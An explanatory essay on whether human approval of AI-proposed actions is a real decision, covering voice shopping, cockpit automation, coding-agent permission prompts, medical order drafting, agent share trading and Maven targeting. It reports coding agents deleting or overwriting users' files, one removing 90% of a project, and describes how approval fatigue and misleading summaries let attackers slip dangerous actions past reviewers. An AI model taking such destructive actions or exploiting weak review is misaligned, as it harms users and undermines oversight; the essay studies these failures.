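A spoken "okay" can mean several things, unlike a button labelled "Pay". In *Contributing to Discourse* (1989), Herbert Clark and Edward Schaefer described how people in conversation establish that they have understood each other. One person presents something, and the other gives evidence of having understood it well enough for the purpose at hand. That evidence can be as slight as a nod, an "uh-huh" or an "okay". Repeating the message in one's own words is much stronger evidence.

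The cook's "okay" may therefore mean only "I heard you, go on". It may instead mean that the cook understands why the assistant suggests this flight, agrees that it is the best one, or wants to buy it. "Do that" is less ambiguous, but people also answer suggestions with "sounds good" or just "okay".

Between people, the next reply usually clears this up. If a friend in the kitchen says, "Great, I'll get my card," the cook can answer, "No, I only meant it sounds good." As with implicit confirmation, the correction comes too late when the next step is the purchase itself.

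Clark and Schaefer's phrase about the purpose at hand applies here too. A vague "okay" is good enough for a chat about flights, but spending $640 calls for better evidence of what the speaker meant, and the word sounds the same in both cases.

Most experiments on voice shopping can't show how often a system would mistake a polite response for a choice, because the participants know they are supposed to choose. When a voicebot asks "Which would you like to choose?", they answer that question. These experiments can still show that voice changes what people choose. But if such mistakes are common in ordinary homes, the experiments understate the total effect of accepting by voice.

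### Answering a real voicebot

The experiments closest to the kitchen purchase are in *Splurging with Alexa* (Park, Han and Sela, 2026). Participants heard an offer from a voicebot, such as Alexa, and answered aloud, while the comparison groups read the same offer and answered on a screen. The groups therefore differed in both how they received the offer and how they answered it.

In one experiment, Park and colleagues gave 171 students a little money ($3 in one of the two laboratories) to spend or keep. They could buy a coffee for $1.50 or upgrade to a coffee and a doughnut for $2.75. With the voicebot, 74.1% upgraded, compared with 60.0% on a webpage, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = .051). Other experiments produced larger gaps. When 175 people chose between a cheaper stadium seat and a pricier one with a better view, 74.0% of voicebot users took the pricier seat,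 compared with 20.4% of the others.

Conversation alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. In an experiment by Park and colleagues about ordering an iPad, 218 students chose between 14-day shipping for $2.75 and two-day shipping for $11.75. A voicebot and a text chatbot used the same script. Among voicebot users, 51.9% chose the faster shipping, compared with 23.8% of chatbot users and 23.2% of people who used an ordinary webpage.

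The most revealing result for the cook's $640 ticket is that voicebot users remembered prices less well than webpage users. Park and colleagues offered students a standard box of chocolates for $20.99 or a luxury box for $34.99, either through Alexa or on a webpage. Alexa described the luxury flavours at some length. Among voicebot users, 51.5% chose the luxury box, compared with 35.0% of webpage users. In a recognition test afterwards, voicebot users answered an average of 1.35 price questions correctly, and webpage users answered 2.47. Both groups averaged 1.51 on the flavour questions.

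So the voicebot users remembered the benefits as well as the readers did but remembered the prices less well. In a similar experiment with headphones, voicebot users also judged the gap between the two shipping prices to be smaller. Park and colleagues think that listening to a voicebot and working out how to deal with it takes up mental capacity. Shoppers need some of that capacity to judge a price, because they have to compare it with something, whereas a benefit like "gold flakes" sounds attractive without any thought.

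Park and colleagues, like Munz and Morwitz, attribute the effect mainly to overloaded memory, whereas Geipel and Keysar argue that listening encourages quick, intuitive thinking even when memory isn't the problem. Repeating the price aloud should help if the problem is memory, but it may not if the problem is listening itself, because the person is still listening. A written price should help in either case.

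Park and colleagues also found that the effect weakened when people talked to a human. Geipel and Keysar's results seem to conflict with this, since their recordings were of human speakers. The difference may be that a person in conversation, unlike a recording, can slow down or rephrase when the listener gets lost. The voicebots in at least some of these experiments also followed a script. If their rigidity contributed to the effect, newer assistants that converse more naturally might produce a smaller one, though these results can't confirm that.

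Sales data offer some support for the laboratory finding that voice makes people choose more expensive versions. A video-on-demand company gave Park and colleagues records from 15,585 households that had started using a voicebot to rent films on their televisions. In the six months after they started, households spent 10.25% more than in the previous six. They rented 3.24% fewer titles, but the average price of a rental rose by 21.81%. As Park and colleagues acknowledge, though, the data are correlational, and a household that has just set up a voicebot may have become keener on films for other reasons.

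### Buying in one click

None of the experiments so far changes what happens after the choice. The best evidence on that comes from online shops with one-click buying. Customers store a card and an address once, and from then on a single click on a product orders it, with no cart or checkout page.

In *Fewer Clicks, More Purchases*, Unal and Park (2021) studied 32 months of records from an Asian retailer of shoes, clothes and other goods, which introduced one-click buying in January 2017. They compared 977 customers who signed up in the first nine months with customers who didn't, drawn from a pool of 17,229. They matched each adopter with non-adopters who had looked similar beforehand.

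In the 12 months after signing up, adopters spent 17.4% more than the comparison suggests they would have spent otherwise. They ordered 5.1% more often and bought 6.2% more items per order. Customers who had previously bought little increased their spending the most, and younger customers responded more than older ones.

The version published in 2023 covers 35 months and again found that adopters bought more often and more items. Its estimate of the rise in spending is higher, at 28.5%, so the size of the estimate evidently depends a good deal on the data and methods.

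The weakness of the design is that customers chose to sign up. Someone who expects to buy more from a shop has a good reason to store a card there, and matching customers on their past behaviour can't fully account for their plans. Unal and Park checked their results against several forms of this problem and still found an effect. They explain that the ideal test would offer the feature to customers at random, but that a retailer would find such an experiment hard to maintain for a year.

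Even a perfectly randomised version would test something slightly different from the cook's question, because one-click buying removes both the review page and the tedium of typing in an address and card number. Unal and Park cite an estimate that about 70% of visitors to online shops abandon their carts during checkout, and a long or complicated checkout consistently ranks among the main reasons. The spending figure, like a seller's drop-off statistics, therefore probably includes both people who would have given up on the form and people who would have changed their minds.

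Unal and Park used data that included product returns to check whether one-click buying made people impulsive, and found only limited evidence that it did. Customers who adopted it visited the website 18.5% more often, spent 9.4% longer on each visit, looked at more pages and bought from a wider range of categories. This suggests that easy payment made them enjoy the shop more, rather than stop thinking about what they bought.

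The one-click customer also still reads from a screen, which shows the product and its price, and has usually found the item without a recommendation from an assistant. The click is a deliberate act on a button that does nothing else. One-click buying is therefore evidence that people buy more when there are fewer steps, but it is weak evidence of how well they decide when those other safeguards are also missing, as in the kitchen.

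### Three times as many purchases on Alexa+

eMarketer's *Early Alexa+ use shows agentic voice drives sales* reports early data showing that customers using Alexa+ complete three times more purchases than those using the original Alexa. eMarketer credits the figure to the trade publication ModernRetail and takes it as evidence that shoppers are ready to let agents complete purchases when the experience is seamless.

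The figure presumably comes from Amazon, which holds the sales records and benefits from the claim. eMarketer doesn't explain the calculation. The figure could measure purchases per customer or per conversation, and it could compare different customers or the same customers before and after they switched to Alexa+. Early users were probably keener on voice assistants than most Alexa owners, so they might have bought more anyway.

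Alexa+ also changed many things at once, so the figure can't show that hearing, speaking or a missing step changed anybody's decision. Customers can brainstorm, compare and buy in a single conversation, book services that the old Alexa couldn't, and use the assistant in a web browser, where they read and click. Some of the extra purchases may not involve a spoken reply. People also bought rather little through the old Alexa, so tripling that amount could still leave a small total.

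### Whether the extra purchases are worse

None of these studies varies hearing, speaking and the presence of a later step in a single experiment, let alone with an AI system that recommends an action and then carries it out. The table shows what each comparison changed.

| Study | What the comparison changed | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Geipel and Keysar | Hearing or reading | Answers to trivia, riddles and logic problems |
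| Geipel and colleagues | Hearing or reading | Ratings of risk and benefit |
| Klesse, Levav and Goukens | Speaking or using the hands | Tempting or sensible options |
| Schindler and colleagues | Speaking or writing | Hotels, films, snacks and student apartments |
| Park and colleagues | Hearing and speaking together | Upgrades and faster shipping |
| Unal and Park | Fewer steps after choosing | Shoes, clothes and other goods |

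The effects of hearing an offer, accepting it aloud and having no later page can't simply be added together, because they may overlap or reinforce each other. If listening already leads someone to ignore the price, speaking the answer may make no further difference. But a later page with the price in writing might help someone who has only heard the price much more than someone who has already read it. Removing that page would then do more harm when people order by voice than when they use an online shop.

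The low stakes are another reason for caution. The student who upgraded from a coffee to a coffee and a doughnut gave up $1.25. People might concentrate more on a $640 fare, which would shrink the effects. But if listeners still took in the fare poorly, the same lapse would cost them far more.

Most of the studies didn't collect evidence about what people wanted, so their results don't show that buying more, or buying the more expensive version, was a mistake. A front-row seat may be worth the money, and someone who chooses the chocolate mousse may enjoy it without regret.

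Schindler and colleagues asked 191 students how satisfied they were after choosing a student apartment with a conversational agent. When the apartments differed in practical matters, such as the distance to the city centre, students who wrote to the agent were more satisfied than those who spoke to it, with average ratings of 5.92 and 5.13. When the apartments differed in pleasant features, such as the view, those who spoke were more satisfied, at 5.88 compared with 5.32. A trip to a cousin's wedding mostly involves practical matters such as dates, fares and refund rules, so on this evidence the cook might be happier after typing. But the students gave their ratings just after choosing and never had to live in the apartments, so the ratings are a limited measure.

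The price results are a stronger reason for concern. People who bought chocolates by voice may have been happy with the luxury box, but many couldn't recognise its price a moment after choosing it. At a decision point, a person must know what will happen before committing, and for a purchase that includes the price. By that standard, some of these buyers hadn't fully made the decision, even if they would have chosen the same box with the prices in front of them.

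## Why do confirmation prompts often fail to produce a decision?

Confirmation prompts can fail because people often approve things without looking at them. In the kitchen purchase, the assistant could respond to "okay, do that" with "That's $640, non-refundable. Are you sure?" and wait for a yes, but the cook may answer as quickly as before. The airline would then have a record of two approvals, even though the extra question had made the purchase slower without making it more deliberate.

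People respond less to a prompt the more often they encounter it, which is called *habituation*. They also tend to follow automated recommendations even when other available information contradicts them (*automation bias*), and to overlook errors when errors are rare. Some prompts leave out what will happen, so even a careful user can't make an informed choice. The right fix depends on the cause, because asking less often might reduce habituation but wouldn't help with a prompt that leaves out the price.

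### Pilots who had to consent

The closest precedent for approving an assistant's recommendation comes from airline cockpits. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, studied automated systems that propose actions the pilot must approve. This arrangement is roughly level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the same level as the kitchen speaker.

Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances, the instructions from air traffic controllers on matters such as altitude and route. Each descent contained a different conflict, which the pilot had to notice in order to refuse the proposed action or step in.

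*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) describes the two kinds of conflict. In a *goal conflict*, the clearance itself is wrong. It may break a regulation or another constraint on the flight, or it may be impossible to follow, such as a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In an *implementation conflict*, the automation does more or less than the pilot expects, or does the job in an unwanted way. For the cook, a goal conflict would be a flight that lands after the family dinner, and an implementation conflict would be the right flight with travel insurance added.

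The pilots in Olson and Sarter's study often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They did particularly badly with implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the automation and to the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do.

According to *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001), pilots in highly automated cockpits no longer scan all their instruments. They look at particular ones to confirm that the system is doing what they expect, so they tend to miss changes they didn't predict. In some flight computers, for example, changing the landing runway also deletes the stored altitude restrictions, because the designers assumed that a new runway means a new descent. When the pilot is only switching to a parallel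 runway, controllers still expect the aircraft to meet those restrictions, but pilots often don't notice that the computer has deleted them.

The cook would probably check the same way, listening for the day and the price and missing a seat fee or a subscription. A confirmation that repeats only the main points would make this worse, because the cook would hear only what they expected.

Showing all the details doesn't solve the problem either, because people can look at them and still miss an error. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page they needed to detect an error failed to notice it. The page was cluttered with numbers that looked alike.

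Olson cites another simulator study, from 1999 and probably part of the same research, which tested a system that automatically loaded clearances into the flight computer. Pilots who used it knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to spot a clearance to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they responded slowly or to the wrong problem, such as by trying to fix an autopilot they presumed was faulty. Entering the numbers by hand seems to have made pilots think about them. Picking a date on a travel website has a little of the same benefit, which is lost when the kitchen assistant fills in the details itself.

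Habituation is unlikely to explain most of these failures, since the pilots flew only eight descents. They were also trained professionals whose job included checking. However, they had an aircraft to fly, and they met a conflict on every descent, far more often than in ordinary work. People who expect fewer conflicts might catch an even smaller share of them.

### Trusting the recommendation

Trust may explain some of the missed conflicts. Olson (1999) reports in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* that high trust in air traffic control contributed to poor detection. A pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to question a clearance. But low trust in the automation also contributed, which is the opposite of what automation bias would predict, so automation bias can't explain all of the results. Pilots who distrusted the automation may have used it less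 and so known less about how it behaved, though this is only a guess.

In a study that Olson describes, a computer that helped pilots plan their routes sometimes failed to consider where dangerous weather was heading, and pilots often followed its risky suggestions. Olson attributes this to the aid's ability to consider more than a person can check. The pilots still had the authority to refuse a suggestion, but it was hard for them to judge whether they should.

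The cook has a similar problem. To check that the Friday flight is the best one, the cook would have to repeat the assistant's search. The cook can learn from a clear prompt ("$640, non-refundable, lands Friday at noon") what they are buying, but not whether a better flight exists. The cook may listen to every word and still say yes because the assistant recommended the flight.

Time pressure makes checking even harder. Olson cites a research review which found that people under time pressure use less information, or use it more shallowly, and tend to stick to one strategy. He gives the 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, as an example. The crew had accepted an unexpected change of approach and meant to fly to a point called Rozo, but they entered "R". The flight computer matched this to a beacon roughly 100 miles away in the opposite direction, and the aircraft turned towards it. The crew took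 almost a minute to realise they were off course, and the aircraft later hit a mountain. Short references like "R" or "that" make such transmission errors easy.

### Prompts that hide the consequences

Programmers who use coding agents answer far more prompts than most people. A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Many ask permission before each risky command. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. The reports covered 13 products, and most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Some described files that agents had deleted, overwritten or leaked, while others described weaknesses that had not yet caused known harm.

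User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information. Some reports had both problems.

One of the uninformative prompts was a request to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in the file, which the prompt doesn't show. A prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had the opposite problem of showing too much code. The user wanted to replace one word in a file, but had to approve a long line of code that also checked for the file and searched it afterwards. Zhong and colleagues argue that users can't make an informed choice in such cases, because the prompt shows the command and not its effect on their files.

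In the 80 cases of automatic approval, by contrast, users saw no prompt because they had switched prompts off, using settings that programmers call "YOLO mode" ("you only live once"). According to Zhong and colleagues, the users accepted the risk because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. One user of Cursor, an AI code editor, turned off its deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

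Turning confirmation prompts off is worse than clicking "yes" without reading them, because someone who still sees the prompts might notice something alarming. An assistant that asks too often may therefore lead people to turn off all its prompts, including the one that would have mattered.

The 290 reports can't be used to estimate how often review fails, because people post about deleted projects but rarely about prompts that worked. Most incidents also had several causes. Zhong and colleagues blamed the AI model in 168 reports and the software that runs it in 218.

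Many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, switch off its confirmation prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. New users automatically approved everything in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

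### Fifty harmless prompts and a dangerous one

*Approval fatigue* is the tendency to approve without checking after many similar requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve, and reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's August 2026 figure was 97%, which the company takes as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

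Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

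Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) stopped the command. According to Anthropic, the testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Habituation would explain the decline, but so would the rarity of dangerous prompts. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching for a target miss it more often when targets are rare. A tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts has had more time to get used to them and also has better reason to expect the next one to be harmless. A third possibility is that the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to vary the number of prompts and the share of dangerous ones independently, and randomize when each dangerous one appears.

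Reading every prompt carefully is also a poor use of time when dangerous commands are rare. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and people catch 13.6% of those. They would have to answer about 7,400 prompts for each dangerous command they stopped, or 20,000 if they caught only 5%. A programmer who stops reading may be making a reasonable bet, even though it occasionally goes badly wrong.

The testers had little to lose because the code wasn't their own, and people may well be more careful with their own files. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to justify replacing most prompts with "auto mode", in which another AI model checks the agent's actions. That model blocked 89% of the same commands.

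Anthropic's data from real use provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own settings and may have been doing different kinds of work, and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

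Many researchers and companies now worry about approval fatigue. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, has an accompanying report on managing AI agents. In that report, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that asking people to approve each action "is already showing strain". They report that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity call approval fatigue a core vulnerability. They also cite work by Google DeepMind on attackers who might wear a reviewer down with prompts, or exploit automation bias by showing a harmless-looking summary.

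The Singapore report includes no original measurements of how often people approve without looking, and one of the two companies it cites is again Anthropic. It shows that people who build agents take the problem seriously, but it adds little independent evidence of how common the problem is.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are inattentive, because most of what they approve may be fine. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 30 of them bad. A perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves 97%. Someone who rejects 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but catches only about one of the bad ones.

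More generally, the share of requests that people reject is

*r* = *bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*

where *b* is the share of requests that are bad, *h* is the share of bad requests that people reject, and *f* is the share of good requests that they reject. The approval rate gives only *r*. Attention shows up in the gap between *h* and *f*: a careful reviewer rejects bad requests much more often than good ones, and an inattentive one rejects both at about the same rate.

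In Anthropic's experiment, testers rejected 13.6% of one kind of dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't report what share of harmless commands the same testers rejected. If that share was close to zero, some testers were evidently reading the prompts. If it was also about 13.6%, the testers as a group couldn't tell dangerous commands from safe ones. Either way, the prompt gave poor protection because the testers let most of the dangerous commands through.

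Independent reviewers could estimate *b* for ordinary users by grading a random sample of requests without knowing which ones the users had approved. Companies could also record how long people spend on each prompt, since nobody can read a long command in half a second. A long pause alone wouldn't prove that the person had read it, because they may have been doing something else. Companies could also ask people afterwards what they had approved, as Park and colleagues asked their shoppers about prices, and track how often people undo an approved action.

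People don't approve everything Claude Code asks. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, so users may reject it because they want something else rather than because it is dangerous.

The comparison doesn't show which feature of a plan makes people more critical. Plans may be easier to understand, come up less often, or be wrong more often. Changing a plan before any work begins also takes little effort. Routine prompts often fail, but a prompt can lead to a real decision in at least some conditions, so how often to ask and in what form remain open design questions.

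Approval rates also leave out what people do between prompts. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic's research found that experienced users approve more automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. The Decoder describes the same research more cautiously, saying that they don't intervene much more often. If experienced users do keep watch, some of them have replaced checking each prompt with monitoring the agent as it works. That can work for an hour-long programming task, which the user can stop halfway, but it wouldn't help the cook, because a ticket purchase happens in a single step.

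### From screens to the kitchen

All of this evidence comes from pilots and programmers working at screens. None of it measures how often people say "yes" to a spoken question without thinking, so it applies to speech only by analogy.

Approval fatigue applies least well to a rare purchase. The cook buys a plane ticket perhaps a few times a year and won't have answered 50 similar questions that afternoon. But a household that also confirms timers, shopping lists and light settings by voice might get used to saying yes, and that habit could carry over to the flight. That depends on whether people treat a question about a $640 purchase as another routine prompt or as something new, and the results from Anthropic's testers don't show which. Most of the testers missed the dangerous command even early in the session, but they had less at stake than the cook.

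The difficulty of checking an unexpected action should carry over much better, because it doesn't depend on repetition. Tuohy, who confirmed a restaurant booking with the wrong weekday, didn't need to be tired of prompts to miss the mistake. Pilots missed conflicts even with training and displays, which the cook doesn't have.

Speech probably makes an uninformative prompt worse. A programmer who doesn't understand a command can leave it on the screen, look inside the file or search for what the command does. A cook who hears "Shall I go ahead with that?" has to remember what "that" was or ask the assistant to repeat it. In the earlier experiments on hearing and reading, voicebot users remembered prices less well than webpage users, which gives some reason to expect that people will forget what a spoken prompt refers to.

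Speech may have an advantage over clicking "approve", which takes so little effort that a programmer can do it hundreds of times in a session. Answering aloud is slower, and hearing an unexpected total might prompt the cook to say "wait, how much?" more readily than a line of code prompts a programmer to investigate. An experiment could test this by having people confirm purchases by voice or on a screen, occasionally including a wrong price or unwanted extra in both, and comparing how often they object.

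## How is the final decision handled in medicine, trading and weapons targeting?

Doctors, investors and soldiers also approve actions that software has prepared, and a wrong approval can do far more harm than buying the wrong $640 ticket. Hospital software drafts prescriptions from what a doctor says to a patient, and a brokerage lets its customers' AI agents buy shares. A US military system lets a user go from a detected target to an ordered strike in a few clicks. People mostly approve these actions on screens, so the three fields offer little direct evidence about spoken approval. They do show where designers place the final human decision when mistakes can do serious harm, although in trading the customer can choose to go without it.

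### Drafting an order and signing it

In medicine, an *order* is an instruction to give a patient something, such as a drug, a blood test or a scan. Doctors enter most orders in the patient's electronic health record, where drafting and signing an order are normally separate steps. An order takes effect only when an authorized clinician signs it, and the pharmacy or laboratory then acts on it. Even after that, a pharmacist can question a prescription before the patient takes the drug.

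In February 2026, two big suppliers of electronic health records added software that drafts orders by listening to the visit. Oracle's Clinical AI Agent drafts prescriptions, tests, referrals and follow-up appointments, according to HLTH's *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent Adds Automated Order Creation Features* (2026). When a doctor mentions a drug, the agent infers the likely dose, frequency and pharmacy from the patient's history, earlier orders, the doctor's saved favourites and the organisation's standards. Epic's AI Charting drafts the doctor's note and "queues up orders based on the conversation", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*. Neither article describes how doctors sign the orders, but HLTH calls Oracle's drafts "ready-to-review", and Epic's queued orders presumably wait for a signature too.

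Suppose a doctor tells a patient, "Let's start you on lisinopril for your blood pressure, and I'll see you in a month." The doctor has chosen the drug and the follow-up aloud, with the patient listening. If Oracle's agent works as HLTH describes, the draft will also contain a dose, a schedule and a pharmacy that the doctor never mentioned. The doctor may first see the dose on the screen just before signing.

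The doctor's conversation with a patient only produces a draft, which the doctor must then sign, whereas in the kitchen example the cook's spoken reply completes the purchase. As long as signing stays separate, a doctor who says "okay" to a patient can't send a prescription by accident.

The software can still draft the wrong order. A doctor might say, "We could do an MRI, but I don't think you need one," and find an MRI among the suggested orders. Microsoft's *Manage orders*, the documentation for a similar product, Dragon Copilot, tells doctors to state clearly that they intend to place an order, because the software uses strict criteria to identify one. Those criteria should keep out the MRI, but they probably also exclude some orders the doctor wanted. A missing order is harder to catch than a wrong one because it doesn't appear on the screen.

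Microsoft calls Dragon's suggestions "memory aids". In the basic version, the doctor can edit or copy the text of a suggestion, read it beside the note, or use it as search terms to find the real order in the health record. A hospital can also set Dragon to send each suggestion to the record system, which matches it to one or more real orders and lists them so the doctor can place them quickly.

The closer connection saves the doctor a search, but it may also remove a moment when the doctor would have noticed the wrong tablet strength. Doctors who pick an order from a short list may end up knowing less about what they have entered, like the pilots whose computer loaded clearances for them. However, a list also protects doctors from typing errors.

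Dragon mostly repeats what the doctor said, so the main danger is a transmission error. Oracle's agent adds details of its own, so it can also make judgement errors. For example, a doctor's usual dose may be wrong for a patient with failing kidneys, but it will look right at a glance because the doctor has prescribed it so often.

Catching such errors matters more than saving time, but the companies' announcements are mostly about hours saved and adoption. Oracle says its agent has saved US doctors more than 200,000 hours since its launch. Epic says that 85% of its customers use its generative AI tools. Neither figure shows how often drafted orders are wrong or how closely doctors read them before signing. The total of hours saved also doesn't distinguish time saved by typing less from time saved by reading less, which could let errors through.

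More accurate drafts can let more errors through if the doctor checks them less carefully. Suppose a doctor signs 40 drafted orders a day, 1% of them are wrong, and the doctor catches 80% of the errors. About one wrong order gets through every 12 or 13 working days. If the software improves so that only 0.5% are wrong, but the doctor comes to trust it and catches just half of the errors, one gets through every ten working days. These numbers are invented, and a doctor's attention might not fall that far, but people do miss more errors when errors are rare.

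### Trading with approval as an option

On May 27, 2026, the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect outside AI agents, such as Anthropic's Claude, to a share-trading account. A customer might tell the agent to rebalance a portfolio or buy more of a share when its price drops. The agent reads the account's balances and positions, chooses a trade and sends the order to Robinhood. The order commits the customer to the trade, and during trading hours an order to buy a popular share at the market price usually goes through almost at once.

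When an AI agent trades on Robinhood, the customer may or may not see the order before the agent places it. SiliconANGLE's *Robinhood opens its platform to AI agents for trading and credit card* (2026) reports that agents will show the customer a trade preview to approve "where appropriate". Robinhood also launched a virtual credit card for agents, and customers switch manual approval on or off when they set up the card. Miami Herald's *Robinhood CEO launches bold agentic AI trading feature* describes "optional manual approval for every purchase" and a preview of the order details as features of both products.

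None of this coverage gives the default approval setting or explains who decides when a preview is appropriate. According to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*, customers are responsible for every trade, including those an agent makes without asking them first. If approval is off by default, some customers will have accepted unattended trading without considering it.

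The arrangement is at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale when approval is on, like the kitchen speaker, and at level 7 when approval is off, because the customer then finds out about a trade only afterwards. Robinhood sends a push notification for every trade, which may look much like a request for approval but arrives too late to stop the trade. Disconnecting the agent prevents only later trades. The customer can sell unwanted shares, but at the market price at that time. Robinhood warns in its risk disclosures that trading of this kind can be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

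The separate account is the stronger protection. The agent can use only the money that the customer deposits there, and at launch it could trade only shares. A customer who deposits $2,000 can lose that money to a misunderstood instruction, but not the rest of their savings. The limit doesn't improve the agent's trading decisions, and the agent could still lose the whole $2,000 in a series of trades that each looked sensible.

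The deposit and the instructions together form a *mandate*, an advance authorisation to act within stated limits. How much the customer has decided depends on the instructions. One of Robinhood's examples for the credit card is an agent that buys a particular sneaker if it drops below $300. The customer has already chosen the shoe and the price, so there is little left to approve. An instruction to "buy more when the price drops" leaves the agent much more to decide, because a falling share may be a bargain or the company may be in trouble.

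The launch coverage doesn't mention spoken approval. But customers bring their own agents, so the conversation that leads to a trade takes place outside Robinhood. Someone could discuss their shares with an agent that accepts speech, hear it recommend selling half of them and answer "do it". The agent would then send Robinhood an order, and Robinhood couldn't tell from the order alone whether the customer had read a preview, spoken a reply or said nothing. According to SiliconANGLE, the agent shows the preview, so even a careful approval might reach Robinhood only through the agent.

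Robinhood says that in a dispute its support team can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did. This should help a customer whose agent sold the wrong share, but it won't help one whose agent followed a bad plan exactly.

Other companies' AI tools stop short of placing trades. When The Decoder wrote about Robinhood's launch, OpenAI had recently let ChatGPT users share financial data for analysis, but ChatGPT couldn't trade shares or move money. To act on its advice, users had to enter the order with a broker themselves. FINRA, which regulates US brokers, lists agents that act without human approval among the new risks in its 2026 report.

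### From a detection to an ordered strike

The Maven Smart System is US military software for intelligence and targeting, built mainly by the data company Palantir. It puts satellite images, drone video, radar signals and other intelligence on one map and uses AI to pick out possible targets. More than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the system at a Palantir conference on March 12, 2026. His demonstration and the account in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* show the path from a detection to a strike:

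1. An AI model finds a possible target in satellite or drone video, and a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen.
2. The user selects the detection and moves it into a targeting workflow. Stanley described this as "left click, right click, left click", as quoted by Bivens, in *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death*.
3. The software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other forces that could carry out the strike, and the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike.
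4. The user picks one and orders the strike.
5. The user watches the result through the same system.

The commitment comes at the fourth step, at least in the software. The user does everything by clicking and acts several times before the order, so nobody accepts a recommendation and launches a strike in a single reply. But the recommendation and the order are close together in the same program.

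Stanley said the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Those transfers were slow, and people presumably made some copying errors. The transfers may also have shown the target to more people, any of whom could have raised a doubt. CSIS cites an assessment of army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated Iraq war cell of more than 2,000.

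Most of those 2,000 people probably weren't there to question targets. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that before such software, staff spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. A smaller team could make better decisions if it spends the saved time on analysis, but each target may get no more attention than before if commanders use that time to strike more targets.

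The demonstration can't show which of these happens. The software requires three clicks, but those could take two seconds or an afternoon, and any discussion, legal advice or authorisation away from the screen wouldn't appear in the demonstration.

Palantir's software can also automatically connect a sensor to a weapon after a human operator approves the target, according to Rozouvan's *Special Report*, an article for the defence publication Janes based on conversations with Palantir representatives in May 2026. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved the targeting information and passed it on with a phone or tablet.

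A Palantir representative gave Rozouvan another example: the platform sends a message over Link 16, a military data network, to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. The release is the commitment, since nothing hits the target without it. But the pilot may know less about the target than the people who selected it and is also flying the aircraft, so the release may not involve much of a decision.

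Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's defence work in the UK, told Janes that a human stays in the loop but that the system can adapt to how far a military "wants to automate targeting", within the law. The customer therefore partly decides how much humans are involved, as with Robinhood.

### What an approval button can show

Palantir and the Pentagon both answer concerns about Maven by citing human control over targeting. Palantir says its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report carried in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said during the 2026 war with Iran that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", DefenseScoop reported.

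Louis Mosley, Palantir's head for the UK and Europe, said in a BBC interview republished by MyJoyOnline that "there is always a human that makes the ultimate decision". The BBC asked him about commanders who are short of time and might order their officers to rubber-stamp Maven's output. He said that was a question for Palantir's military customers, who decide who makes which decision. The Pentagon declined to tell the BBC who would be responsible if something went wrong.

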